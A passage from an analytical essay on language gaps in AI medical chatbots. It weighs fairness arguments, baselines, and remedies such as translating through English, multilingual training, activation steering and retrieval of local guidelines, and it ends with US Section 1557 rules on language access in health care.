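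A language gap may also be unfair because it compounds earlier disadvantage. *Justice, Inequality, and Health* raises the possibility that a health inequality is more unjust when the people who suffer it also suffer discrimination. If so, a ten-point loss in accuracy is more unjust for a woman whose family was kept out of decent schools by a past government than for a well-insured man in Tokyo. Earlier disadvantage may also help cause the gap. *Implicit bias in digital health* points out that people who are offline, who are often older, poorer or in remote areas, are almost absent from the text that models learn from. After a product launches, people who get bad answers may stop using it, so the developer hears less from them and has less reason to improve it.

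This argument explains why one language gap can be more serious than another of the same size, but it requires evidence of past oppression in each case, and a low test score is not such evidence.

### Whether any answer is better than none

In *Health information for all*, a 2024 article in the medical journal BMJ, Tang and colleagues warned that language models could narrow the digital divide in health information but might widen it in low- and middle-income countries. They reported that GPT-3.5, when asked in Vietnamese about the symptoms of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gave information about Parkinson's disease.

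Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2024), who coordinates Healthcare Information For All, a global network that campaigns for reliable health information, published a reply. He agreed that models work better in the main languages, but thought it more important to ask how they affect the overall gap in access to health information. Vietnamese speakers already had much less health information than English speakers. He argued that even an imperfect chatbot could greatly increase what they can find, and he expected chatbots to improve. He doubted that the Parkinson's answer would hurt anyone, since the user would see that it was wrong, and worried more about plausible mistakes.

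Pakenham-Walsh and Tang and colleagues can both be right, because Vietnamese speakers can have more reliable information than before while English speakers gain even more. Since 2024 the strongest models have improved much as Pakenham-Walsh expected, and one strange answer from GPT-3.5 is now weak evidence about how models perform in Vietnamese, which has plenty of text online. The warning from Tang and colleagues still applies to many open models in Swahili and Zulu.

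A poor answer can be better or worse than none, depending on what the person would otherwise do. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models get about 80% of yes-or-no health questions right, compared with 50% to 70% for ordinary search engines. Someone who would have searched the web probably gains from switching to a good chatbot. But a mother who would have taken her feverish child to a clinic may be worse off if she waits because of a fluent answer. Pakenham-Walsh suggests that speakers of less common languages should know about the shortcomings of chatbots. That would help, but the mother could not tell from a general warning which answers to distrust.

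If the chatbot does leave her better off, it would be a mistake to take it away, but she could still complain that it is worse than it needs to be. If a water company pipes clean water to one village and cloudy water to the next, the second village may be better off than when it used the river. It is still fair to ask why the second village did not get clean water too, especially if the extra cost was small.

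### Intentions, the uneven web and asking in English

No one set out to give Zulu speakers bad medical advice. This affects how much to blame a developer, but intent is not part of the definitions of inequity. One of Whitehead and Dahlgren's principles is that good intentions are not enough and that someone must check policies for harm. Their example is health reforms that made sick people pay more for care and pushed some into poverty. Researchers have also reported language gaps in medical answers since at least 2023. A developer that knows about its gap and could cheaply reduce it is now choosing to leave it.

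Developers can also say that they did not make the web so uneven. Choudhury and Deshpande consider a version of this defence that separates luck from work. A model trained mostly on English handles Dutch better than Japanese because Dutch resembles English, and this counts as luck. The money and effort people have put into building a language's datasets count as work. On this view, a gap is acceptable if it reflects differences in work but not if it reflects luck.

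The distinction makes very little sense for patients, though it makes some for languages. A Zulu speaker with chest pain did not decide how much anyone would spend on Zulu datasets, so for her the gap is entirely a matter of luck. Norheim and Asada make a similar point about genes. A woman who inherits a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer gets more attention from doctors, even though no institution caused the mutation. In their view, what counts is whether institutions can respond. The defence is also only partly true, since developers' choices of training text seem to have added to the imbalance.

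A more practical reply is that people can ask in English, which is often sensible for a bilingual professional but not possible for everyone. Jin and colleagues called their study *Better to Ask in English*, although Bui and colleagues object that it did not test whether English answers were more useful to the people asking. People who can switch to English tend to have had more schooling or to have a relative who will help. Those who cannot include older people, recent immigrants and people who left school early, many of whom also find it hardest to see a doctor. Even someone who gets by in English at work may not know the word for a burning pain when urinating.

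Relying on help from others also has drawbacks. *Justice and Access to Health Care* gives the example of a university department whose coffee lounge has no wheelchair access. A colleague in a wheelchair can say that her access is unequal even if someone fetches her as much coffee as she wants. A woman who has to ask her nephew to type a question about contraception in English is worse off, because she also gives up her privacy and may decide not to ask. Software could translate for her instead, but then the developer would be the one adapting, which is what critics of the gap want.

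### Choosing a baseline

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the same answer with different things. Researchers who test language gaps usually compare a Swahili answer with the English one. Pakenham-Walsh compares it with the help people had before. A third option is to compare it with a minimum standard of safety that doesn't depend on the English answer.

The English baseline shows what the same product can already do, so it is a good guide to what a developer could improve. But comparison with English can mislead on its own. In *HealMed*, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell slightly more than GPT-5.4's between English and Zulu, but it was still about two points higher in Zulu. That two-point difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, a Zulu speaker would be better off with Gemini, the model with the larger gap. A developer could also close the gap by making the English answers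 worse, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Whitehead and Dahlgren accept it and hold that the only fair way to narrow a gap is to bring the worse-off group up.

Someone deciding what to do tonight is right to compare a chatbot with whatever other help she can get. But that help is a poor measure of what she is owed, because the worse her health service is, the lower the standard the chatbot has to meet. If the nearest clinic is a day's walk away, almost any chatbot looks like an improvement, and a government could use its own neglect as an excuse for buying a bad one.

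A minimum standard avoids both problems. It might require that a chatbot recognise emergencies, recommend no dangerous doses and write clearly enough for patients to follow. Some philosophers defend a similar idea, a "decent minimum" of health care. But it is hard to decide where to set the standard, and a model that barely meets it in Swahili can still give far better advice in English.

Providers should use the minimum standard to decide whether a chatbot gives medical advice in a language at all, and developers should use the comparison with English answers to decide what to improve next. The decision is harder when a chatbot falls below the minimum but is still better than anything else people have. The provider could keep it running but limit it to what it does safely, such as recognising emergencies, giving clinic phone numbers and showing answers that a health worker has already written.

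### Judging an upgrade that helps English more

Suppose a company upgrades its chatbot. English accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and Swahili accuracy from 60% to 70%.

| | English | Swahili | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 80% | 60% | 20 points apart |
| Correct after | 95% | 70% | 25 points apart |
| Wrong per 1,000 questions before | 200 | 400 | Twice as many in Swahili |
| Wrong per 1,000 questions after | 50 | 300 | Six times as many in Swahili |

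The upgrade makes things worse by the standard of equality. Whitehead and Dahlgren recommend tracking both absolute gaps and ratios, because the two can move in opposite directions. Here both get worse, but how much the ratio worsens depends on whether one counts correct or wrong answers. Swahili speakers got 75% as many correct answers as English speakers before the upgrade and 74% after it, while the ratio of their wrong answers to English speakers' wrong answers tripled.

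By the standard of priority to the worst off, the upgrade is an improvement, because Swahili speakers get 100 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions. But the company might have had a better option. Imagine that, for the same money, it could have raised English to 88% and Swahili to 76%. The upgrade it chose adds 15 points in English and 10 in Swahili, or 25 in total. The alternative adds 8 and 16, or 24. If the two groups ask equally often and each point in Swahili counts w times as much as a point in English, the alternative is better when

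8 + 16w > 15 + 10w

which is true when w is greater than 7/6, or about 1.17. Anyone who thinks that a gain for Swahili speakers matters even a fifth more than the same gain for English speakers should prefer the alternative.

Sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough, can be used to judge the upgrade only after someone has decided how much is enough. If a chatbot needs to be 65% accurate, the upgrade is a success, because Swahili passes for the first time. If it needs to be 75% accurate, Swahili fails both before and after the upgrade, and English had already passed. If it needs to be 90% accurate, the upgrade brings only English up to the standard. The kinds of errors a chatbot makes also matter. A Swahili version that got 70% of answers right but never missed an emergency might be acceptable for some uses, while one that got 90% right but sometimes recommended fatal doses would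 not be.

Some of these verdicts seem to conflict, but they concern different questions. The company should release the upgrade, since holding it back would hurt both English and Swahili speakers. Norheim and Asada's principle allows this, because it holds that people should have equal health unless equality would require making someone less healthy or technology cannot improve health further. They also accept unequal results where closing the gap would sacrifice too much overall health or too much of other goods, such as education. But none of these exceptions covers a company that could have chosen the alternative for the same money, so in that case the 25-point gap would be unfair even though the upgrade was an improvement.

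### Which of two equal models to choose

A health ministry may have to choose between models that score about the same on average. Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers usually pick the model with the highest average, often without explaining why. An average can hide large differences between languages. In one test of labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, two older models averaged 72.6% and 72.3%, but the first scored 15.9% in its worst language and the second scored 43.1%. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend that even people who care most about the average should settle a near-tie by choosing the model that scores higher in its worst language.

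They also give an argument for the higher minimum that does not depend on sympathy for the worst off. A ministry often doesn't know how many questions will come in each language. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be a model's scores, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of questions in each language, which add up to 1. The share of correct answers will be

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A model's average score cannot fall below its score in its worst language, whatever share of questions comes in each language. It would fall that low if every question came in that language. A ministry that wants to guard against the worst case should therefore pick the model whose lowest score is highest.

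Most ministries know more than that about their populations. Of the two models with nearly equal averages in *HealMed*, Gemma was about 24 points better in Zulu and Qwen was about 5 points better in the higher-resource languages. If those languages are a fair stand-in for English, Gemma gives more correct answers overall once about 18% of questions are in Zulu, even if the ministry weights every patient equally. Below that share, the choice depends on how much extra weight the ministry gives to Zulu speakers. Because the difference in Zulu is so large, a ministry with any substantial number of Zulu speakers should choose Gemma.

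But Gemma got only half of the Zulu questions right, which would fail any sensible minimum for medical advice. The ministry should use neither model for unsupervised advice in Zulu if a better one is available. It should also check that a very low score is real, as Choudhury and Deshpande advise.

A single number for fairness calls for the same caution, so a ministry needs the score for each of its languages. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) compared models in Indian languages using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It found that models tended to raise their average by improving most where they were already good, while equality between languages hardly changed. Even a perfect Gini coefficient of zero could mean that all the languages score equally badly. *DEPART* (2026) criticises such summaries for not separating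 the possible causes of a gap.

### Who should do what

According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2024), Tang and colleagues divide responsibility among six groups: policymakers, research funders, technology companies, researchers, health workers, and the communities whose languages are poorly represented. The list is reasonable, but when all six are responsible, each can wait for the others to act. It would be better to assign each group the work that only it can do.

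Only developers can change how a model learns, and often only they know which text it learned from. They should test medical answers in every language they offer, publish the results, and restrict advice in languages where it is unsafe. Han and colleagues similarly call for regular publication of test results and of what developers did about the problems. They also want more languages in the training stage where people rate a model's answers. A developer may reasonably say that it cannot afford to do this for thousands of languages, but it should then tell users which ones it has tested and avoid answering questions about chest pain with equal confidence in all of them.

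Health services cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can choose which one to use. When a hospital puts a chatbot on its website, the chatbot's advice becomes part of the hospital's care, so the hospital shares responsibility for the language gap. It should choose a model based on scores in the languages its patients speak, ask patients and staff to report bad answers, and keep its interpreters.

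Governments have to fund language support that companies will not. Han and colleagues describe MkulimaGPT, a chatbot that helps farmers identify diseases in maize. Its developers lacked Swahili data and got money from a private foundation to collect it. Medical advice in a country's official language should not depend on finding a private donor. Governments can also require developers to report results by language. Whitehead and Dahlgren recommend checking how a policy affects each group, since an average can hide harm to one of them. Smaller and poorer countries will find it hard to impose such rules alone. Han and colleagues cite a UN report that 100 firms, mostly in the United States and China, account for about 40% of the world's private investment in AI research and development. Countries that share a language would have more influence if they bought and tested models together.

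Ministries, medical societies, charities and other publishers of health information hold local facts that more English text would not supply. They should publish their main guidance in the languages people speak and let developers reuse it. Han and colleagues propose an international database of clinical guidelines, probably with commercial licences to help pay for it. Licence fees could keep the database up to date, but they could also exclude the small local teams most likely to build something for Wolof or Yoruba speakers, unless those teams had free access.

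Speakers of a neglected language know best which words people in their communities use for symptoms and which advice they could never follow. Whitehead and Dahlgren distinguish real participation from token consultation, and here the difference depends partly on pay. If these speakers have to write and check medical data in their language for free, the people harmed by the gap will also bear the cost of closing it. Developers pay people to rate answers in English, and they should pay Zulu and Wolof speakers for the same work.

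## Technical ways to narrow the gap

Developers, health services and users can reduce a language gap without waiting for more online health information in languages such as Zulu. They can route the question through English, retrain the model, adjust its internal values as it runs, or give it better documents to work from. Most of these methods bring answers in other languages closer to the English answer, so they favour consistency over adaptation to local conditions, which depends mainly on local guidelines and locally written material.

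| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main cost | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating through English | Anyone, including the user | Each translation can add an error | Consistency |
| Reasoning before answering | Anyone whose model offers it | Slower answers, more computing | Consistency |
| Training on translated medical text | Developers, or anyone with an open model | Data and graphics processors | Consistency |
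| Steering the model's internal numbers | Anyone running an open model | Matched questions in both languages | Consistency |
| Retrieving local guidelines | The provider of the chatbot | Collecting guidelines and keeping them current | Adaptation |
| Writing new health material in the language | Health ministries, charities, medical societies | Experts' time | Adaptation |

### Translating through English

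The simplest remedy is to use software to translate the patient's question into English and the model's English answer back into the patient's language. One model can do most of this in a single reply. *No One Fits All* (2026), a study of how to choose a prompting method for each case, includes a prompt that tells the model to translate a question into English, reason step by step and then answer. Translation requires no retraining, but it makes the reply slower, and each translation can introduce errors.

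Translation software can introduce dosing errors. In 2010, Iman Sharif and a colleague published a study of Spanish medicine labels that pharmacy computers had produced. *Accuracy of computer-generated, spanish-language medicine labels*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that half of the labels contained an error, and that "once a day" had become "eleven times per day" on one. According to Pharmacy Times, the programs had left "once" and some other common words in English, and "once" means eleven in Spanish. ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* describes a man who took 11 pills of each of his two blood pressure drugs because of that word.

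In a chatbot that works through English, a translation error in either the user's question or the model's answer could cause harm. Suppose a man writes in Spanish that he took "once pastillas" (eleven pills) last night. If the software leaves "once" untranslated, the English reads "I took once pills". The model may interpret this as meaning he took his pills one time, as prescribed, and reassure him when he needs an emergency department. If the question is translated correctly but the model gives the wrong dose in English, the software will translate the wrong dose into perfect Spanish. And if the model correctly writes "one tablet once a day" but the return translation keeps "once", he reads an instruction to take eleven. He sees only the Spanish, and a doctor who later checked the English record would find nothing wrong with the answer. Current systems are unlikely to mistranslate such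 a common word, but they can make the same kind of error with rarer ones.

Whether the detour is worth the risk depends on how weak the model is in the patient's language. Let E be the share of questions it gets right in English and L the share it gets right in the patient's language. Let s be the share of correct English answers that are still correct after both translations. If translation never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the detour helps when

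s × E > L, or s > L / E

In *HealMed*, Llama 3.3 scored 78.6% in English and 36.4% in Zulu, so L / E is 0.46. Translating through English would help a Zulu speaker even if it made half of the correct answers wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% in English and 78.6% in Zulu, so translating would help only if more than 93% of the correct answers stayed correct after translation.

Results in Persian fit this pattern. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,236 questions from Iranian medical exams, both in the original Persian and in an English translation by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

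| Model | Original Persian | Translated into English | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1% | 80.7% | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 79.1% | −3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.1% | 73.3% | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.0% | 73.5% | +6 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 38.7% | 50.0% | +11 |
| Dorna2 8B (trained for Persian) | 34.9% | 51.2% | +16 |

Translation helped the weaker models a lot and slightly hurt the two strongest. The test covers only translation out of Persian, because the models answered with an option number, which did not need to be translated back. With full written answers, the losses would probably be larger and the gains smaller.

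Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues also report that models answered 3% to 10% of the questions correctly only in Persian, and they attribute this to clinical and cultural details that translation removed. As with the Arabic exam questions, some of these correct answers were probably close to guesses, but the concern about lost details is reasonable. A question translated into English gives fewer hints that the patient lives in Iran, and if the English answer uses American thresholds, its Persian translation will too. A service that translates through English should therefore tell the model which country the patient is in.

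Translation leaves a gap outside medicine too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged 17.9% of Romanian claims correctly, 50.5% after machine translation into English, and 80% when the material was originally in English. Translation raised a Qwen model's accuracy by only about eight percentage points. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a study of 11 African languages, found that translating the questions did not always make a significant difference.

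### How well models translate medical text

The case for translating through English has become stronger as translation has improved, though how much it has improved depends on who is checking. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 American leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. That makes 704 translations, of which the models completed 702 (content filters blocked two). The researchers ran five checks:

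1. The same model translated its text back into English, and a program called LaBSE rated how close the result was in meaning to the original, where 1 is identical.
2. Other programs compared each translation with a professional one.
3. A different model did the back-translation, in case a model tends to undo its own mistakes.
4. LaBSE compared the four models' translations with each other.
5. The researchers counted how many of 213 English medical terms the models had left in English, since a text full of English words is easy to turn back into English.

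On the back-translation check, the models' average scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Tagalog (0.950) and Haitian Creole (0.955), which have very little text online, scored about as high as Spanish (0.954) and Vietnamese (0.953). Using a different model to translate the text back changed the average by only 0.001. The table gives the results of the last two checks.

| Language | Text online | Similarity between models' translations | English medical terms kept |
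|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | High | 0.951 | 21% |
| Vietnamese | High | 0.948 | 25% |
| Russian | High | 0.943 | 17% |
| Chinese | High | 0.939 | 19% |
| Arabic | Medium | 0.973 | 20% |
| Korean | Medium | 0.940 | 22% |
| Tagalog | Low | 0.941 | 68% |
| Haitian Creole | Low | 0.934 | 24% |

Tagalog stands out, but medical Tagalog often borrows English terms. Translations into the two low-resource languages that kept more of these terms did not score higher. However, in the comparison with professional translations, the low-resource languages scored significantly lower than the high-resource ones (0.837 versus 0.879).

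No bilingual person read any of these translations for the study. Anyaegbuna and colleagues accept that their programs could miss an invented dose, or "do not take" turned into "take", which are the errors that matter most. The back-translation score may also reward word-for-word translation. The professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, lower than most of the models' own translations, and it is hard to believe that the professionals were worse. The leaflets are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The study tested only translation out of English, so it can't show how well a model would translate a patient's Tagalog question into English.

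Results are much worse in tests with human judges. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the Seattle Children's Hospital test mentioned earlier, which covered 34 real sets of instructions in 148 sections. Professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or software had translated it. The table shows how often a section had an error that could delay or impair care or harm the child.

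| Language | Professional translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% |
| Chinese | 20% | 52% |
| Somali | 13% | 92% |

In one error, a warning to check the position of a child's feeding tube became a warning about a "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". An instruction to take rescue medicines disappeared.

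The software was Azure AI Translator, a Microsoft program built only for translation. The hospital avoided large language models because it feared they would invent content, so the Somali result is not evidence about GPT-5.1 or Claude. Real discharge notes are also messier than a published leaflet, and the professionals' translations had to be good enough for a human reader rather than a similarity score. Any of these differences could explain the contrast with Anyaegbuna and colleagues.

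Error rates also depend on whether a study counts sentences or sections. *Beyond translation*, a review, cites a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which over 90% of sentences were free of important errors when ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese. If 90% of sentences are sound and a section has five of them, the chance that all five are sound is 0.9⁵, or 59%. About four sections in ten would then contain an error, which is much closer to the figure of half of all Chinese sections than the sentence count suggests.

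Earlier human ratings of language models were mixed. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a study of children's discharge instructions in Haitian Creole, where the rate of potentially serious errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professionals. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested September 2024 versions of translation tools in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none from ChatGPT-4, although each tool translated only four texts per language. Haitian Creole translation has probably improved a great deal since the 2024 study, but people who read the language would need to confirm this.

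Translating speech is even harder. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on segments of real clinic conversations in six languages, including hesitations and fillers. The app's error rate was 33.3%, against 4.8% for the interpreters, and the app did worse in the less common languages. People who speak to a chatbot because they cannot write easily may have the same problem.

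A translator can correct a model's draft of a hospital leaflet before anyone reads it, and US rules require this check for important documents. A chatbot's answers reach patients without it. Translating through English is therefore easiest to justify when the model is weak in the patient's language and no stronger model is available.

### Training on medical text in more languages

A developer can instead train the model further on medical questions in the languages where it is weak. Yang and colleagues did this with four small open models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to make the GlobMed-LLMs. They translated existing English and Spanish medical questions into the 12 languages they tested. For the two 4-billion-parameter models, they also had a much larger open model, gpt-oss-120B, write three worked solutions to each question. They favoured questions where the solutions agreed on the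 right answer, had another model check the reasoning, and translated each solution into a randomly chosen language. The training used 16 expensive graphics processors.

The average improvement of nearly 40% is relative to each model's starting score. In percentage points, the two 4-billion-parameter models gained 15 and 18.

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 4 billion | 42.0% |
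| MedGemma-4B after GlobMed training | 4 billion | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after GlobMed training | 4 billion | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 58.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 64.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | 67.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not published | 77.3% |

The gains were largest in the low-resource languages, where one score more than tripled. The trained Qwen model beat Gemma 3 27B, which is almost seven times its size, but was 5 points behind gpt-oss-20B, another open model, and 15 behind Gemini. A clinic with a good enough computer or a reliable internet connection would do better with one of the larger general models.

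The gains may also overstate how much medicine the small models learned. Most of the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the models had already been trained on the test's format and style. Yang and colleagues did not test them on open-ended questions like those patients ask. They cannot release the trained models because one of the collections contains restricted hospital data, but the code and most of the training data are public.

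A Swedish experiment addresses some of these doubts. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, translated about 142,000 English training questions into Swedish and trained two models small enough for a laptop. Training on the correct options alone raised Swedish accuracy by at most 9.4 points. Training on worked solutions to the Swedish questions raised it much more and reduced the gap with English to 0.3 points or less. The best model's Swedish accuracy rose from 23.5% to 52.0%. The best version of each model also gained 28 to 44 points on exams originally written in Swedish, so the improvement was not limited to translated text.

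Even so, a model that gets almost half of its questions wrong should not advise patients. Molavi and colleagues point out that it scored comparably to the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20B, but they ran the larger model with its reasoning step off. The starting score of 23.5% is also close to what guessing would produce, and malformed answers counted as wrong, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

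Letting a model reason before it answers may help as much as training. Six of the larger models in the Swedish study could answer with or without reasoning. They lost an average of 6.2 points in Swedish without it, and only 1.7 with it. Reasoning does little for a model that barely understands the language, though. In *HealMed*, Qwen3-32B scored 30.3% in Zulu with reasoning on.

A model trained on translated text also learns the translator's mistakes. Molavi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to translate their test questions and had other models check for errors. These models corrected about 10% of the translations, and another 6% had a confirmed error but no accepted correction. Swedish has plenty of text online, so translation errors are likely to be a worse problem in languages with less.

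One of these is Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, where 28% of queries to a local chatbot concerned health care. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate 39,077 medical questions and answers into Tetun. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated a sample of the translations 4.02 out of 5, compared with 4.43 for a human translator's versions. Training Google's Gemma 4 12B on the translations raised its score on 325 exam questions by 10.8% in relative terms, which would turn 50% into about 55%. The gain was modest, but the training needed only one consumer graphics card.

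Speakers of a language that developers leave out of training may not benefit. The training data for GlobMed-LLMs did not include Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested small models that a clinic could run itself and found that 5% of their English responses were harmful, compared with 38% of their Hausa responses (25% after a review of the labels). MedGemma-4B, one of the models that Yang and colleagues started from, returned nothing for most Hausa prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B often replied in Swahili. A leading commercial model gave no harmful answers in either language.

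### Steering a model's internal numbers towards English

Steering changes how a model processes a question without retraining it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a steering method called MedVL-XLRepE for questions about medical images, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs.

They begin with pairs of questions that have the same image and meaning, one in English and one in, say, Bulgarian. For each pair, they record the list of numbers that represents the last token of the question at one of the model's middle layers. Subtracting the Bulgarian list from the English one gives the shift between the languages, and averaging these shifts over many questions gives a general correction. They then add a finer correction from the most similar groups of questions, for example those about the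 same part of the body. Call the combined correction v, and the numbers for a new Bulgarian question h. The model continues from

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + 0.1v) / ‖h + 0.1v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the list treated as an arrow in space. The formula moves h a small way towards English and then restores its original length. With only two numbers, if h is (1, 2) and v is (2, −1), adding a tenth of v gives (1.2, 1.9), which the last step shrinks very slightly. Real models use thousands of numbers.

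Wang and colleagues tested the method on three open models and seven languages, using half of their 2,071 questions to calculate the corrections and the other half to measure their effect. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.38 percentage points. Before the corrections, the models averaged 62.3% in English and 56.5% in the other languages, so the method closed about 40% of the gap.

The largest gain, 6.33 points, was for Qwen3.5-9B in Bulgarian, on questions that combined an image with notes about the patient. That is 18 more correct answers out of 284 and the best of 84 results, so chance probably contributed. The steered Bulgarian score (69.0%) was higher than the English score (64.8%), which is odd for a method that only moves the model towards English.

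Steering takes little compute, but it requires matched questions in every language and access to the model's internal numbers. A hospital could not use it with GPT or Gemini, whose developers keep those numbers private. It also cannot supply anything missing from the model's English answers, such as the phone number for an ambulance in Sofia. The evidence so far covers only multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about images.

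### Retrieving local guidelines

A chatbot can use retrieval-augmented generation to give answers that suit local care. It searches a collection of guidelines, adds the relevant passages to the question and answers from them. It should choose the guidelines by the patient's country rather than their language.

The best measured effect is the 18.9-point gain on international cases that Bergamaschi and colleagues found when they gave Gemini models the right edition of the reference work. Schlicht and colleagues also supplied the correct text, in their case Wikipedia passages, but a chatbot in actual use has to find that text first.

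*IndoNutriQA* (2026) measured the search and the answers separately, for questions in Indonesian about clinical nutrition. The top-ranked passages were mostly relevant (a precision of 73 out of 100), but the search found only about a third of the information needed (a recall of 36). The answers mostly did not follow the passages (a faithfulness score of 13 out of 100). The model that wrote them, mt5-base, is small and old. A current model would almost certainly do better, but it still could not follow guidelines that the search missed.

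*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device system of this kind for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers think the surest improvement would be to add more international guidelines and more protocols from Tanzania and Zanzibar, with the exact doses and steps a nurse needs. In principle, a nurse could ask in Swahili and get an answer based on an English or German text, but the developers have not measured how well this works.

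Much of the cost comes from maintaining the collection. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) lets software fetch its guidelines directly, and *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) built a search system on a copy from July 2025. That copy will miss any later change unless someone updates it. A ministry whose protocols exist only as scanned pages would first have to convert them to text. A chatbot that quotes an out-of-date national guideline may be just as wrong as one that quotes none, and users may find it more convincing.

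### Writing new health material

Retrieval cannot help if nobody has written the guidance down. Most projects presented as building medical data for a low-resource language translate English text, which adds words in the language but few local facts. De Jesus and Nunes list several, including a medically reviewed collection of 3,694 questions and answers about maternal health in English, Luganda, Runyankore and Swahili. Another project uses a glossary to correct medical translations into Tetun. A glossary takes little work to produce and helps translators and chatbots use the same word for the same disease.

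There is little direct evidence of how much new native-language material improves a chatbot's answers. Takase and Honda found that more Japanese text improved answers about Japanese culture, which suggests that native-language text would help with local questions. But such text is not enough if it contains little medicine. PersianMind, a model trained specially for Persian, scored 24.2% on the Iranian exams in tests by Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues, about the same as guessing among four options.

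New material can help people before developers train models on it. If Senegal's health ministry published a page in Wolof on what to do about a child's fever, with the national emergency number and the drugs that local clinics stock, parents could read it the same day and a chatbot could retrieve it. A few hundred such pages on the questions people ask most would probably help Wolof speakers more at first than another hundred thousand translated exam questions.

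## What use in medicine requires

A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website takes on legal duties that the company behind the model may not have. In the United States, most of these duties come from Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes on several grounds, including national origin. The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines national origin to include a group's linguistic characteristics, so giving Vietnamese speakers worse care because of their language can count as discrimination.

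### Who US law covers

The rules apply to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), organisations that receive financial assistance from it, and the insurance marketplaces that the Act created. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) write in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that the rules cover virtually every organisation in the health system, including hospitals, clinics, nursing homes and insurers.

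The Section 1557 rules usually do not cover a company whose chatbot people use at home. Financial assistance means grants, loans, subsidies and similar help, but not ordinary purchases, so selling a model to the government does not bring a company under the rules. An HHS grant to build a health chatbot probably would, but the rules might cover only the funded project, because they cover all of an organisation's operations only if its main business is health.

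It is less clear whether the rules cover a company that supplies a chatbot to a hospital. Youdelman and de Kervor list contractors of federally funded organisations among those covered, but the regulation's definition of a recipient does not mention contractors. The hospital has to follow the rules either way.

| Use | Does Section 1557 apply? |
|---|---|
| A woman at home asks ChatGPT about a rash | Probably not |
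| A charity with no HHS funding runs a health chatbot | Probably not |
| A federally funded hospital puts a chatbot on its website | Yes, to the hospital |
| A nurse at that hospital asks a model for possible diagnoses | Yes, including a rule on decision tools |
| The hospital translates discharge instructions with AI | Yes, and a qualified translator must usually review them |

Many Americans who ask chatbots about their health are in the same position as the woman with the rash, so the main US law on language in health care does not protect them.

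### What meaningful access means

Covered organisations must take "reasonable steps to provide meaningful access" to each person with limited English whom they serve or directly affect. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* adds that language help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the person's privacy and ability to make their own decisions. A hospital must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. It cannot require patients to bring their own, and it can use a child to interpret only in an emergency, until a qualified interpreter arrives.

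"Reasonable steps" is a flexible standard. The head of the HHS civil rights office must give substantial weight to how important the programme and the particular communication are to the patient. A chatbot that gives visiting hours would therefore need less checking than one that advises on chest pain. The regulation sets no minimum accuracy for a chatbot in Vietnamese, and no limit on how much less accurate it may be than in English.

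The rule on machine translation is more specific. A qualified human translator must review the text if any of these is true:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The lawyer Christina Nguyen points out in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026) that many health care documents meet at least one of these conditions. When HHS wrote the rule, it declined a request to make translators check every machine translation.

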